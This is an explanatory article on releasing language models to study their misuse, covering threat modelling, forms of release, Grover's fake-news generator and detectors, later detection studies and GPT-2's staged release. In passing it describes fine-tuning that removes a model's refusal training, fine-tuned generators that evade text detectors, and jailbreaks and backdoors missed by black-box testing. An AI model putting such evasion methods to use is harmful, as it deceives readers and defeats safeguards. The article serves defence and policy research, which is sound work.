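# Releasing language models to study their misuse: how researchers stand in for attackers, and how release is decided

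## What threat modelling is, and the ways a language model can be released

Some researchers who study the misuse of language models build the tool a wrongdoer would want, then release it in whole or in part so that others can work on defences. The practice became a public controversy in 2019. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, its text generator, and a few months later a team at the University of Washington released Grover, a generator of fake news articles, reasoning that defenders need strong generators to train and test against. The objection to such releases is that attackers can download them too. Both sides took their vocabulary from computer security, where people have long argued over whether to publish attacks.

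A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. To write, it draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole document is therefore a product: p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁). The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The largest Grover model had 1.5 billion weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so the model's behaviour, through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can turn a general model into one that drafts legal letters, or a generator into a detector, which sorts machine-written from human-written text. It can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with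 the weights and suitable computers can do all of this without asking permission.

### How security engineers model threats

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2024) reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists nearly the same four. The manifesto, written by Shostack and fourteen others, also warns against focusing on adversaries, or any other single part of the problem, at the expense of the rest.

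Every threat model includes a simplified picture of the system, profiles of possible attackers with their goals and methods, and a catalogue of threats, according to Infosec Institute's *What is threat modeling?*, which summarises work at Carnegie Mellon University. For attacks on machine-learning systems, NIST (2025) describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities range from sending queries to a hosted model to tampering with its training data. NIST calls attackers black-box if they know little or nothing of how the model works inside, white-box if they know its design and training data, and grey-box if their knowledge falls in between. The white-box attacker is a strong assumption, but researchers make it to learn how a defence performs in the worst case.

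Threat modelling usually produces a document. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, describe it as the main engineering record of a design's security analysis, listing the threats the designers foresaw and their answer to each. It can also list what they did not try to withstand, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder with physical access to the machine. Which threats are included depends heavily on whose harm the designers consider. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of a wireless medical implant that only health workers configure. If it broadcasts personal data around the clock, the patient loses privacy, though the people who operate it may notice nothing wrong.

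### A worked example: a news platform

Suppose a platform carries articles from thousands of websites and accounts, and expects some of them to start posting fabricated stories written by machines. The platform has to protect its readers' ability to rely on what they read. It doesn't need to ensure that humans wrote the articles, since some outlets already use software to fill templates with true news.

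*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Grover, describes the attacker in its threat model. People who make fake news mostly want to earn advertising money from clicks or to spread propaganda, and both aims require control over content. They need a generator that can write to a given headline, in the style of a given outlet, with a plausible date and byline; fluency alone is of little use to them. Attackers can have modest budgets. The paper puts the cost of building the largest Grover model at $10,000 for data and $25,000 for computing, which a small business could afford.

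A platform can train a detector on as much genuine news as it likes, but it has few fakes from any one attacker, because it gets them by catching and blocking accounts, and a new account has no record. Zellers and colleagues suggest that platforms scan articles on upload, as video sites scan for pornography, and keep people involved in the decisions. In a hypothetical day of 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written fakes, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 fakes and also flag 495 genuine articles. If the platform deleted every flagged article without human review, it would remove about five genuine articles for every fake.

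The analysis covers only the attackers that someone thought to include. Zellers and colleagues assumed an attacker who generates a whole article from scratch, and named others they had not studied, such as one who alters a few sentences of a real article, generates comments or fabricates images. Shostack's last question, which here means asking whether the platform's detector works, is harder still. The platform needs machine-written fakes to test the detector on, and it has hardly any. It can wait for an attack and learn from that, or somebody can first build the kind of generator an attacker would use.

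### Two senses of "threat model", and the habit of publishing attacks

The Grover paper uses "threat model" in its ordinary sense, a description of an attacker's aims, resources and methods. Rowan Zellers extended the term to the generator itself in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay published the same year in the online magazine The Gradient. The essay calls the largest Grover "the most effective threat model currently available" for machine-written fake news. In this sense, a threat model is a working system that stands in for the attacker. Researchers can change how its words are selected, adapt it to other subjects and test detectors on its output.

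An attacker can learn from a description what defenders fear, but a generator also gives the attacker the means to act. Kohnfelder and Shostack expect some people to call even a description a roadmap for attackers, though they think the benefits of publishing far outweigh the dangers. Unlike a description, a working generator shows that an attack is feasible, but it is not evidence that anybody wants to carry it out or would prefer it to paying people to write the same lies.

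Zellers's second sense is close to an older term in security research, "proof of concept", which means a demonstration that an attack can succeed, built to warn defenders. Researchers at Endgame, a security firm that joined the software company Elastic later in 2019, explained why they publish these demonstrations in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, a response to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. They wrote that publication shows defenders their blind spots and that open code makes it harder to pass off a cherry-picked result. One Endgame release was a program that learned to alter malicious files until a machine-learning virus scanner let them through. The researchers published it with the best defence they knew. They had targeted a scanner that resembled commercial ones but did not replicate them, and they considered the program a very early warning because attackers had easier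 and cheaper ways past a scanner.

Under the custom of responsible disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker first and the public later, after leaving time for a fix. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces both sides of the 2019 debate over releasing GPT-2 to this custom. OpenAI called its gradual release of the model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", while its critics, and the teams that later published text generators, adopted the security arguments for prompt and full disclosure.

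The analogy between publishing a software flaw and publishing a text generator is weaker than either camp would like. A published flaw leads to a patch, which stops the attack wherever people install it, but publishing a generator leads at best to a better detector, and the generator still works against everyone the detector does not protect. The Endgame researchers wrote that convincing fakes are attacks on human perception, and that there will always be people new to the internet who have not yet learned to distrust what they read. Despite their own openness, they doubted that every amateur should have the full GPT-2.

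### Forms of release, from a paper to open weights

How much a release helps either side depends on the access it gives them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating after something has gone wrong, starts by establishing the investigator's access and sorts it into the same black-, grey- and white-box categories that NIST uses for attackers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. One of the six, staged access, is really a way of moving along the scale over time. Five forms of release cover most research on misuse.

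The most cautious way to release a language model is to publish a paper and keep the model private. Outsiders can examine the method and the reported results, and with enough money they can try to rebuild the model from its description, but they cannot test the original. Attackers can use the description too, and the developer cannot take it back, so this approach is safe only if rebuilding the model is difficult or expensive. Zellers, writing in The Gradient, thought that a serious adversary would probably ignore Grover's published weights and train a bigger model.

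A demonstration adds a web page where visitors can try the model. Researchers can get a rough sense of its quality and collect some text for a detector, though seldom as much or as varied as a proper study needs. A malicious visitor can also get usable text in small amounts, and the operator can take the page down at any time. Zellers thought this a poor compromise because such a page would probably either fail to prevent misuse or hamper research into defences.

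With monitored access, the weights stay on a provider's servers and users send requests through a chat window or, from other software, through an application programming interface (API). Researchers can run thousands of tests, but they usually have only black-box access, meaning they see the model's outputs but not its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that this is also typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of black-box testing. No sample of prompts covers everything people might ask, so the findings depend on the evaluator's skill in writing prompts. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets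 off). A provider can give evaluators more access by showing the probabilities behind each word or by letting them fine-tune the model on their own data. This helps them, but the probabilities can also reveal the model's size and design. Evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

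An attacker with an account can use a strong model without owning the hardware, but the provider can refuse requests, keep logs and close the account. The provider may also retire the version of a model that researchers tested, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

Under vetted access to weights, the developer checks who is asking and why before handing over the model. The University of Washington team shared the largest version of Grover this way with more than 30 research teams, while anyone could download the smaller versions. Anyone with the weights can watch the model's internal activity as it processes a text, calculate how each weight affects the result, and fine-tune the model towards any objective they choose. Charnock and colleagues expect this white-box access to give the most accurate assessments, because it can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning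 the model misses entirely. An attacker can get the weights only if an applicant deceives the vetters or a copy leaks. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, write that stealing weights gives an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

The developer can ask for its copies back under a contract, but cannot be sure that a recipient has deleted them. Some white-box tests avoid this problem because evaluators can run them through an API or on the company's premises, so the weights never leave the company. Vetting is also slow, and Zellers conceded that the Grover team had made up its rules entirely by itself.

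An open-weight release involves no vetting, so anyone can do what a vetted researcher could do, and can study the same version for as long as they keep the file. This still falls short of full transparency, because *AI Forensics* counts the training data and the process that produced the model as part of white-box access, and developers often publish weights without either. Attackers gain most from this kind of release, since they can fine-tune the safeguards away and run the model where no provider is watching. The developer can't reverse the release, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not those people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

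Much of the argument over that decision is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and that baseline keeps changing. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If that gap holds, a company that published the weights of a leading closed model would give attackers cyber capabilities they could otherwise expect to download in about half a year, and the marginal risk would be the harm they could do with that head start.

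## Grover, 2019: a fake-news generator released as a threat model

A University of Washington team built Grover to write fake news good enough to train and test a detector on, which the news platform in the worked example lacked. Their main argument for releasing it, based on their experiments, was that the best detector of a generator's text is the generator itself. If so, a developer who withholds a generator to keep it from attackers also keeps the best detector from defenders.

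### How Grover writes an article

Zellers and colleagues treated fake news as a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary writes fake stories meant to go viral or persuade, and the stories have to look real to both human readers and the verifier. The verifier has to tell real stories from fake ones with few fakes to learn from. They expected an arms race between the two and wanted to prepare for stronger adversaries than those active at the time. As far as they knew, people still wrote most online disinformation by hand.

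Users of earlier generators typically typed an opening and let the model continue, which gave them little control over the result. Grover treats an article as five fields: the domain (the outlet's web address, which stands in for its style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. It learns the joint probability of these fields and can write any of them from whichever others the user supplies.

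This requires a special training setup, because a language model writes from left to right. A model trained only on headlines followed by bodies could write a body from a headline, but could not easily do the reverse. Five fields have 5! = 120 possible orders, too many to train on one by one. The team instead split each training article's fields at random into two groups, kept a standard order within each group, and trained the model to predict the first group and then the second. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to learn. They also left out individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover could work from incomplete information or none.

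To generate a missing field, the program gives Grover the known fields, followed by a marker that opens the missing one. Grover then writes until it produces the closing marker. In the paper's main example, the user provides a domain, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism. Grover writes the body, then a byline, then a new headline that fits the body better than the user's.

The team trained Grover on RealNews, a collection of 120 gigabytes of articles that 5,000 news sites published between December 2016 and March 2019. They kept articles from April 2019 for testing. They used GPT-2's architecture and trained three sizes: Grover-Base with 124 million weights, Grover-Large with 355 million and Grover-Mega with 1.5 billion. Training Grover-Mega took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips and cost $25,000, at $0.30 per core-hour.

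Grover predicted an article's body better when it was given the metadata. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Grover-Mega's perplexity on the April articles was 8.7 with metadata, and across the three model sizes metadata lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9. The two smaller GPT-2 models were more than five points worse than Grover models of the same size, possibly because OpenAI had trained them on much besides news.

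### How readers rated the articles

The team paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 400 articles. A quarter were genuine news and a quarter were human-written propaganda. Grover-Mega wrote the other half, using metadata from either news or propaganda articles. Three people rated each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness. Grover's news scored lower than human-written news, but its propaganda scored higher than human-written propaganda, with an average trustworthiness of 2.42 compared with 2.19. The team found this difference statistically significant.

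The researchers checked whether Grover's propaganda had gained those points by being off topic. Raters found it slightly less on topic than the human-written articles, giving it 2.64 out of 3 for matching the headline, compared with 2.85.

The result is narrower than the heading "Humans are Easily Fooled by Grover-written Propaganda" suggests. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a question that the authors acknowledge emphasises style. A score of 2 meant "a bit fishy", so the average rewritten article was still closer to fishy than to trusted. The study did not measure whether readers believed the claims. Some of the gain may also come from imitating another outlet's style. In one printed example, Grover took an article attacking water fluoridation from Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, and rewrote it and its headline in the style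 of the Huffington Post.

### Grover as a detector

To turn Grover into a detector, the team added a marker at the end of each article and trained the model to output "human" or "machine" from its internal state at that point. They started from a snapshot taken after 700,000 of the generator's 800,000 training steps, so the detector was similar to the generator but not identical. They trained every detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles and tested it on 8,000 more, where random guessing would score 50%. For each pairing of generator and detector, they reported the result for the generator setting that made detection hardest.

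The other detectors included GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that reads a text in both directions at once and normally classifies text better than one-directional models. The table gives the percentage of articles that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Weights | Text by Grover-Mega | Text by Grover-Large | Text by Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
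| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| FastText (word counts) | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

Grover-Mega scored 91.6% at detecting its own text, compared with 68.0% for BERT-Large, but Grover-Mega is more than four times the size of BERT-Large. The lead is smaller between models of similar size. Grover-Large beats BERT-Large by 11.5 points on Grover-Mega's text, and Grover-Base beats BERT-Base by about four. Grover did have an advantage over other designs, but about half of the gap between Grover-Mega and BERT-Large comes from using a bigger detector.

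These scores assume that the verifier has 5,000 fakes from the same generator it faces. With only 16 to 256 articles by Grover-Mega and no other fakes, the verifier did little better than chance. When the team added articles by Grover-Large to bring the total to 5,000 fakes, accuracy rose to around 78%. This experiment gives the paper's best support for releasing a stand-in for the attacker, because it shows that a weaker, related generator can help defenders who have caught only a few of the attacker's articles.

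### Why a generator can recognise its own text

The team traced Grover's advantage to two kinds of evidence in generated text. The first is drift. In training, the model only predicts the next word of something a person wrote, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model draws an odd word, others become more likely. When Grover-Mega drew words at random from its full distribution, the resulting articles had a higher perplexity than human ones, as measured by Grover-Mega itself, and the gap widened as the articles went on.

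A common remedy is top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. At each step the program keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that set. At p = 0.96, it discards the least likely words, which together hold at most 4% of the probability. This limits the drift, but the program never picks a word from the discarded tail, as people occasionally do.

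If each word of a human text has probability p of falling inside the set, the probability that all n words do is pⁿ. For 100 words and p = 0.96, this is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. If a detector can identify where the tail begins, the absence of tail words from a 100-word passage is good reason to suspect that a machine wrote it, and their absence from a whole article is better reason.

This calculation assumes that Grover's probabilities describe human writing correctly, so that each word a person writes has exactly a 96% chance of being in the set, whatever came before. Real prose will differ. If the chance were 98%, the probability that all 100 words fall in the set would be 13%, and a writer with a plain vocabulary might stay inside the set for pages. The set's total probability is also usually somewhat higher than p, because adding the last word usually pushes it past the target. But even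 at 98%, the probability for 1,000 words is about two in a billion, so the argument is far stronger for news articles than for short posts.

An attacker can choose the sampling threshold p to make detection as hard as possible. A detector can pick up on text that drifts from human writing, which happens when p is too high, or on the absence of unlikely words, which happens when p is too low. Grover-Mega's text was hardest to detect with p between about 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" hypothesizes that Grover may be the best detector of its own text because its probabilities best show where the unlikely words were cut off. BERT assigns different probabilities, so it would misplace the cutoff. The experiments do not rule out other explanations.

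### Zellers's case for release

One of three reasons Rowan Zellers gave in The Gradient for releasing Grover was that the model could do little damage at the time. News articles run to several paragraphs and draw on wide knowledge of the world, so people and machines have many chances to notice mistakes. Grover could spot its own articles at least 92% of the time and GPT-2's 96% of the time, though it had seen none of GPT-2's in training. Attackers would also need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message. This assessment is calmer than the paper's conclusion, based on the same model, that the threats were "real and dangerous".

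Zellers also argued that withholding Grover would not stop anyone who mattered, because data and training together cost only $35,000 and real adversaries could afford a larger model. (Later releases put claims of this kind to the test.)

The remaining reason for release was that researchers need the weights to study defences. Detectors catch weak generators easily, so Zellers expected the most effective attacks to use very strong ones, and therefore ranked Grover-Mega as the most effective threat model then available. With the weights, other researchers could also fine-tune the generator into a detector.

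The team acted on this argument in stages, at first giving Grover-Mega only to groups they had vetted, more than 30 by the time of the essay. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, job title and purpose. The licence in the University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, which also covers Grover-Mega, allows use only for research and education. It forbids malicious use, profit and passing the files on, and makes the recipient responsible for any consequences, but gives the university no right to inspect what recipients do or to make them delete their copies. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists Grover as another case where developers held back the large versions.

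On 17 September 2019 the team stopped vetting applicants for Grover-Mega and let anyone download it. They reasoned that several months had passed, other developers had published large models, and the release was unlikely to do much harm. OpenAI had still not released its GPT-2 model of the same size.

### Larger generators, and a detector that cannot write

Two of Zellers's reasons conflict. If serious adversaries will train something larger than Grover-Mega, then defenders who hold Grover-Mega are in the same position as the smaller detectors in the table. Grover-Large scored 79.5% against the next size up, and Grover-Base scored 71.3% against a generator twelve times its size. The paper nonetheless called Grover an effective detector "even when the generator is much larger". The detectors also had 5,000 of the larger model's articles to train on, which no defender would have early in an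 attack. Defenders can train larger models too, and a big platform can outspend most propagandists, but they would then be relying on the published method more than on the released weights.

OpenAI's researchers found the same weakness in their own detectors. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that, under top-p sampling, a detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was right 99.3% of the time on that model's text but 79.3% of the time on the largest model's. A detector trained on the largest model's text did about equally well on both, which is a reason to give defenders text from the strongest generator available. Later evidence is less discouraging for defenders who have only a smaller generator. *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports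 that no detector worked on every generator tested, but that one trained on a medium-sized model's text could also detect text from the larger version of that model.

The OpenAI report more directly challenges the claim that the generator is the best detector. Its strongest detectors used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that fills in missing words and isn't built to write text from start to finish. RoBERTa also differs from GPT-2 in its architecture and in how it divides text into fragments. The larger version has 356 million weights, under a quarter of the full GPT-2's 1.5 billion, yet after fine-tuning it identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. RoBERTa also consistently beat GPT-2 models of equal size at detecting GPT-2 text. Solaiman and colleagues called their findings "in part contrary" to Grover's and suggested that a model that reads in both directions can be better at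 detecting text but less useful for generating it.

The 95% and 91.6% scores are not directly comparable, because Grover's team used news articles and allowed each detector 5,000 fakes, while OpenAI's used general web text. The OpenAI result is still enough to refute the general claim. It also weakens the case for release, because the Grover team wrote on its project page, *Grover* (2019), that "strong disinformation detectors will also be strong disinformation generators". RoBERTa is a counterexample, because OpenAI could publish a strong detector without giving anybody a new generator. OpenAI did warn that attackers might use the detector to practise evading it.

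Outsiders could also train such a detector without the full GPT-2's weights. In May 2019, when only the two smallest models were public, OpenAI published text samples from all four. A developer who wants to help defenders can therefore release a generator's output without releasing the generator. Solaiman and colleagues agreed with Zellers that releasing large generators benefits defence, but replied that it "enables misuse itself" and that the defences are not impenetrable.

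### What researchers learned by altering the models

Zellers's third reason is strongest when an attacker changes the model, because researchers cannot learn the effects of that from a fixed set of samples. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, which had access to GPT-2 as an OpenAI partner, fine-tuned copies of it on four collections of extremist writing and tested the output with Grover's online detector. Grover had done well on ordinary GPT-2 text, but its accuracy fell steeply on text from the fine-tuned copies, most of which it labelled as human-written.

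The Middlebury researchers still saw some use in the detector. It labelled nearly all human writing correctly, so they argued that if it flagged even 1 or 2% of a network's posts, experts could reasonably suspect the network of using a language model. That inference holds only if the false-alarm rate is well below 1%, and their sample was small. A test with no mistakes on 100 human texts, for example, would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

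Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, used Grover-Mega's weights to test whether detecting machine-written text is the same as detecting false text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, they had Grover add short statements to CNN stories and sorted the statements into true and false by hand. A detector trained on examples told the true additions from the false ones 71% of the time. In another test, they reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing negations. The detector scored 53% with two changes per article, barely better than guessing, and 65% with ten. It could still spot a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy.

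Zellers and colleagues knew that their detector relied on patterns in the text rather than on evidence. They treated "machine-written" as a useful warning sign because few honest newspapers used language models in 2019. Once reporters use the same software as propagandists, a detector of machine writing flags the work of both. Schuster and colleagues recommended methods that check claims against outside sources. Their study is a reason to release Grover as a research tool, since they fine-tuned its weights to do the work, but also a reason not to rely on it as a defence.

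### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested self-detection more widely in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, using 23 models to detect text from 15 generators. Their method compares the probability a model gives a text with the probability it gives slightly altered versions, without training on examples. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Generators usually did well on their own text, but a Meta model with 125 million weights came within 0.07 of them on average. On text from ChatGPT, whose probabilities the researchers could not see, that small model scored 0.81 and a version more than fifty times larger scored 0.58.

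Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, tried to build a practical system from the idea. They trained 20 open-weight models to recognise their own output and added a detector for one OpenAI model. The system labelled a text machine-written if any of the 21 detectors did. It caught 98.8% of machine-written texts, but about a third of the texts it flagged were human-written, and its overall accuracy was 71.3%. A single detector based on Microsoft's Phi-4, trained on text from all the generators, reached 99.6% accuracy.

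The comparison was somewhat unfair to self-detection. Each self-detector had to tell its own writing from other models' writing as well as from human writing, and the 99.6% was measured on word fragments while the 71.3% was measured on whole texts. But a platform does not know which model an attacker used, so it would have to combine detectors in some similar way, and their false alarms would add up. The researchers also expect lower scores outside their controlled data.

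An attacker who fine-tunes a model and keeps it private is a harder problem. The 2025 paper *DACTYL*, which presents a collection of test texts, criticises two leading detection benchmarks for leaving out such generators. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), of Canada's National Research Council, included them in *When Detection Fails*. They played a "reasonably sophisticated threat actor" and produced about 505,000 posts on eleven controversial topics. Fine-tuning a model to imitate social media cost at most $26 and took at most three hours.

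Fine-tuning the generator affected detection far more than the wording of the prompt did. A RoBERTa detector trained on the exact generator's output was 99.9% accurate on posts by the ordinary GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 71.6% accurate on posts by a fine-tuned version. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector used as is, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, and that of human readers fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

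Dawkins and colleagues then tested whether defenders could use a similar model in place of the attacker's, as releasing a stand-in assumes. Detectors trained on text from an unmodified model were only 50 to 56% accurate on text from fine-tuned models. For one fine-tuned model, accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 78.2% when the training text came instead from a model that differed only in how many example posts it had learned from. The results did support Grover's idea in one respect. On each of four fine-tuned Llama models, a detection method that uses a model's probabilities worked best with those of the model that had written the posts. But defenders can't get those probabilities if the attacker keeps the model private.

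The posts were short, which makes detection harder. In 2019, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy. The Canadian results may therefore overstate how hard detection is for full-length news, although the authors expect the problem to extend to every kind of text.

Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained RoBERTa detectors and set each to wrongly flag about 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were checking caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85%, but they caught only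 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

A detector trained on one model's rewrites did not reliably work on those of another model from the same company. Training on one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while training on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. Similar vocabulary predicted success better than a shared maker did, and detection got worse the more two models differed in the words they used.

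Running all 23 detectors side by side to cover every version caught nearly every rewrite but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture falsely flagged only 0.8% of them but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, a commercial product that some journals and conferences use, flagged one human abstract in 5,000 and missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of rewrites, depending on the version.

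The detector that OpenAI published in 2019 works poorly on text from newer models. When Nakajima and Mizuno used it and three other public detectors without further training, each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version. *WaveDetect* (2026), which compares detectors on successive versions of commercial models, likewise reports that a RoBERTa detector scored 0.62 on GPT-4o and 0.31 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where guessing scores 0.5.

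Defenders now need text from each new generator more than they need any particular generator's weights. Nakajima and Mizuno got all their OpenAI rewrites through the company's API, and Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. Neither method provides text from an attacker's private model. For social media, Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining the text with other signals, such as how often an account posts and whether groups of accounts act together. OpenAI gave similar advice in 2019, reasoning that a good enough generator would eventually leave nothing in the text to detect.

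## GPT-2, 2019: staged release and three tiers of malicious actor

While the Grover team tested detectors on its own generator, OpenAI watched for people trying to misuse the smaller versions of GPT-2. It released the model in four steps, from smallest to largest, over nine months of 2019. Between steps, it monitored online forums, gave a few outside groups access for research, and tracked rival models. OpenAI found little threat from the people it could observe, but it had almost no information about the groups most capable of harm.

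### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, lists four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI published a small version and withheld the larger models, the training code and the data. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it had chosen correctly. It knew some researchers could reproduce the full model, but expected that withholding it would initially limit how many did and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

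In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane traces the decision to staff trying out the model during training. A senior member of OpenAI recalled people urging him not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. He also said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, because OpenAI wanted to change the field's publishing habits before models became more dangerous. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote that a similar design of theirs might generate realistic long articles, and OpenAI's staff wanted to set the terms of the debate before other laboratories released such generators. The release therefore had two aims, to limit misuse of GPT-2 and to set a precedent, and it could achieve one without the other.

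In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release" and said it would publish the models in order of size, studying the effects after each step.

| 2019 | Size made public | Released with it | Studied before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Paper and code for generating text | Uses of the small model, talk of misuse, rival models |
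| May | 355 million | Text samples from all four sizes, a simple detector | Credibility of hand-picked stories, detection, bias |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts | Credibility of unselected stories, fine-tuning on extremist texts, stronger detectors |
| November | 1.5 billion | Final report, detector based on RoBERTa | |

(OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts, 117, 345 and 762 million, for the three smaller models.)

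For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others would publish something similar, and the demand for good uses. It also drew on evidence of actual use and on experts' inferences about unobservable uses. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest model but much less than the full one, and that many actors could already train an equivalent model.

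### The dispute of February 2019

Many researchers doubted that GPT-2 was new enough to be dangerous. One of them, quoted by Shevlane, joked that its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "so it's dangerous now". GPT-2 did score 17.5 against the earlier model's 18.3. But it improved much more on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, where it scored 8.6, the previous best was 99, and people score between 1 and 2. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to this gain in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, though he granted that most of it came from more data and computing power. The LAMBADA result is more relevant to fake news articles, which have to stay coherent over several paragraphs.

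Zelikman was replying to *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in The Gradient by Hugh Zhang, one of the magazine's editors. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know what they can do. In his example, Stalin's censors could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody has heard of it. By this reasoning, publishing GPT-2 would help protect the public.

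Zhang also thought the samples were too poor to misuse. OpenAI had picked its showpiece, a story about unicorns that speak English, from several attempts, and readers may not notice nonsense in such an absurd story. For example, the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. This argument became somewhat weaker when one of GPT-2's creators pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. Zhang corrected the essay and noted that the right samples were much closer in quality to the showpiece. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit.

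Zelikman worried less about long articles than about astroturfing, the faking of grass-roots support. Fake comments in favour of repealing US net-neutrality rules had been recognisable by their nearly identical wording. A program like GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments on any subject, and flaws that spoil a long article hardly matter in a comment. This is a good reply to the Photoshop argument, because readers who know that machines can write comments still can't tell which ones are machine-written, and may come to distrust the real ones too. Zelikman considered ways people might adapt, such as verifying every user's identity or trusting only people they know, and found that each would take something valuable away from the internet.

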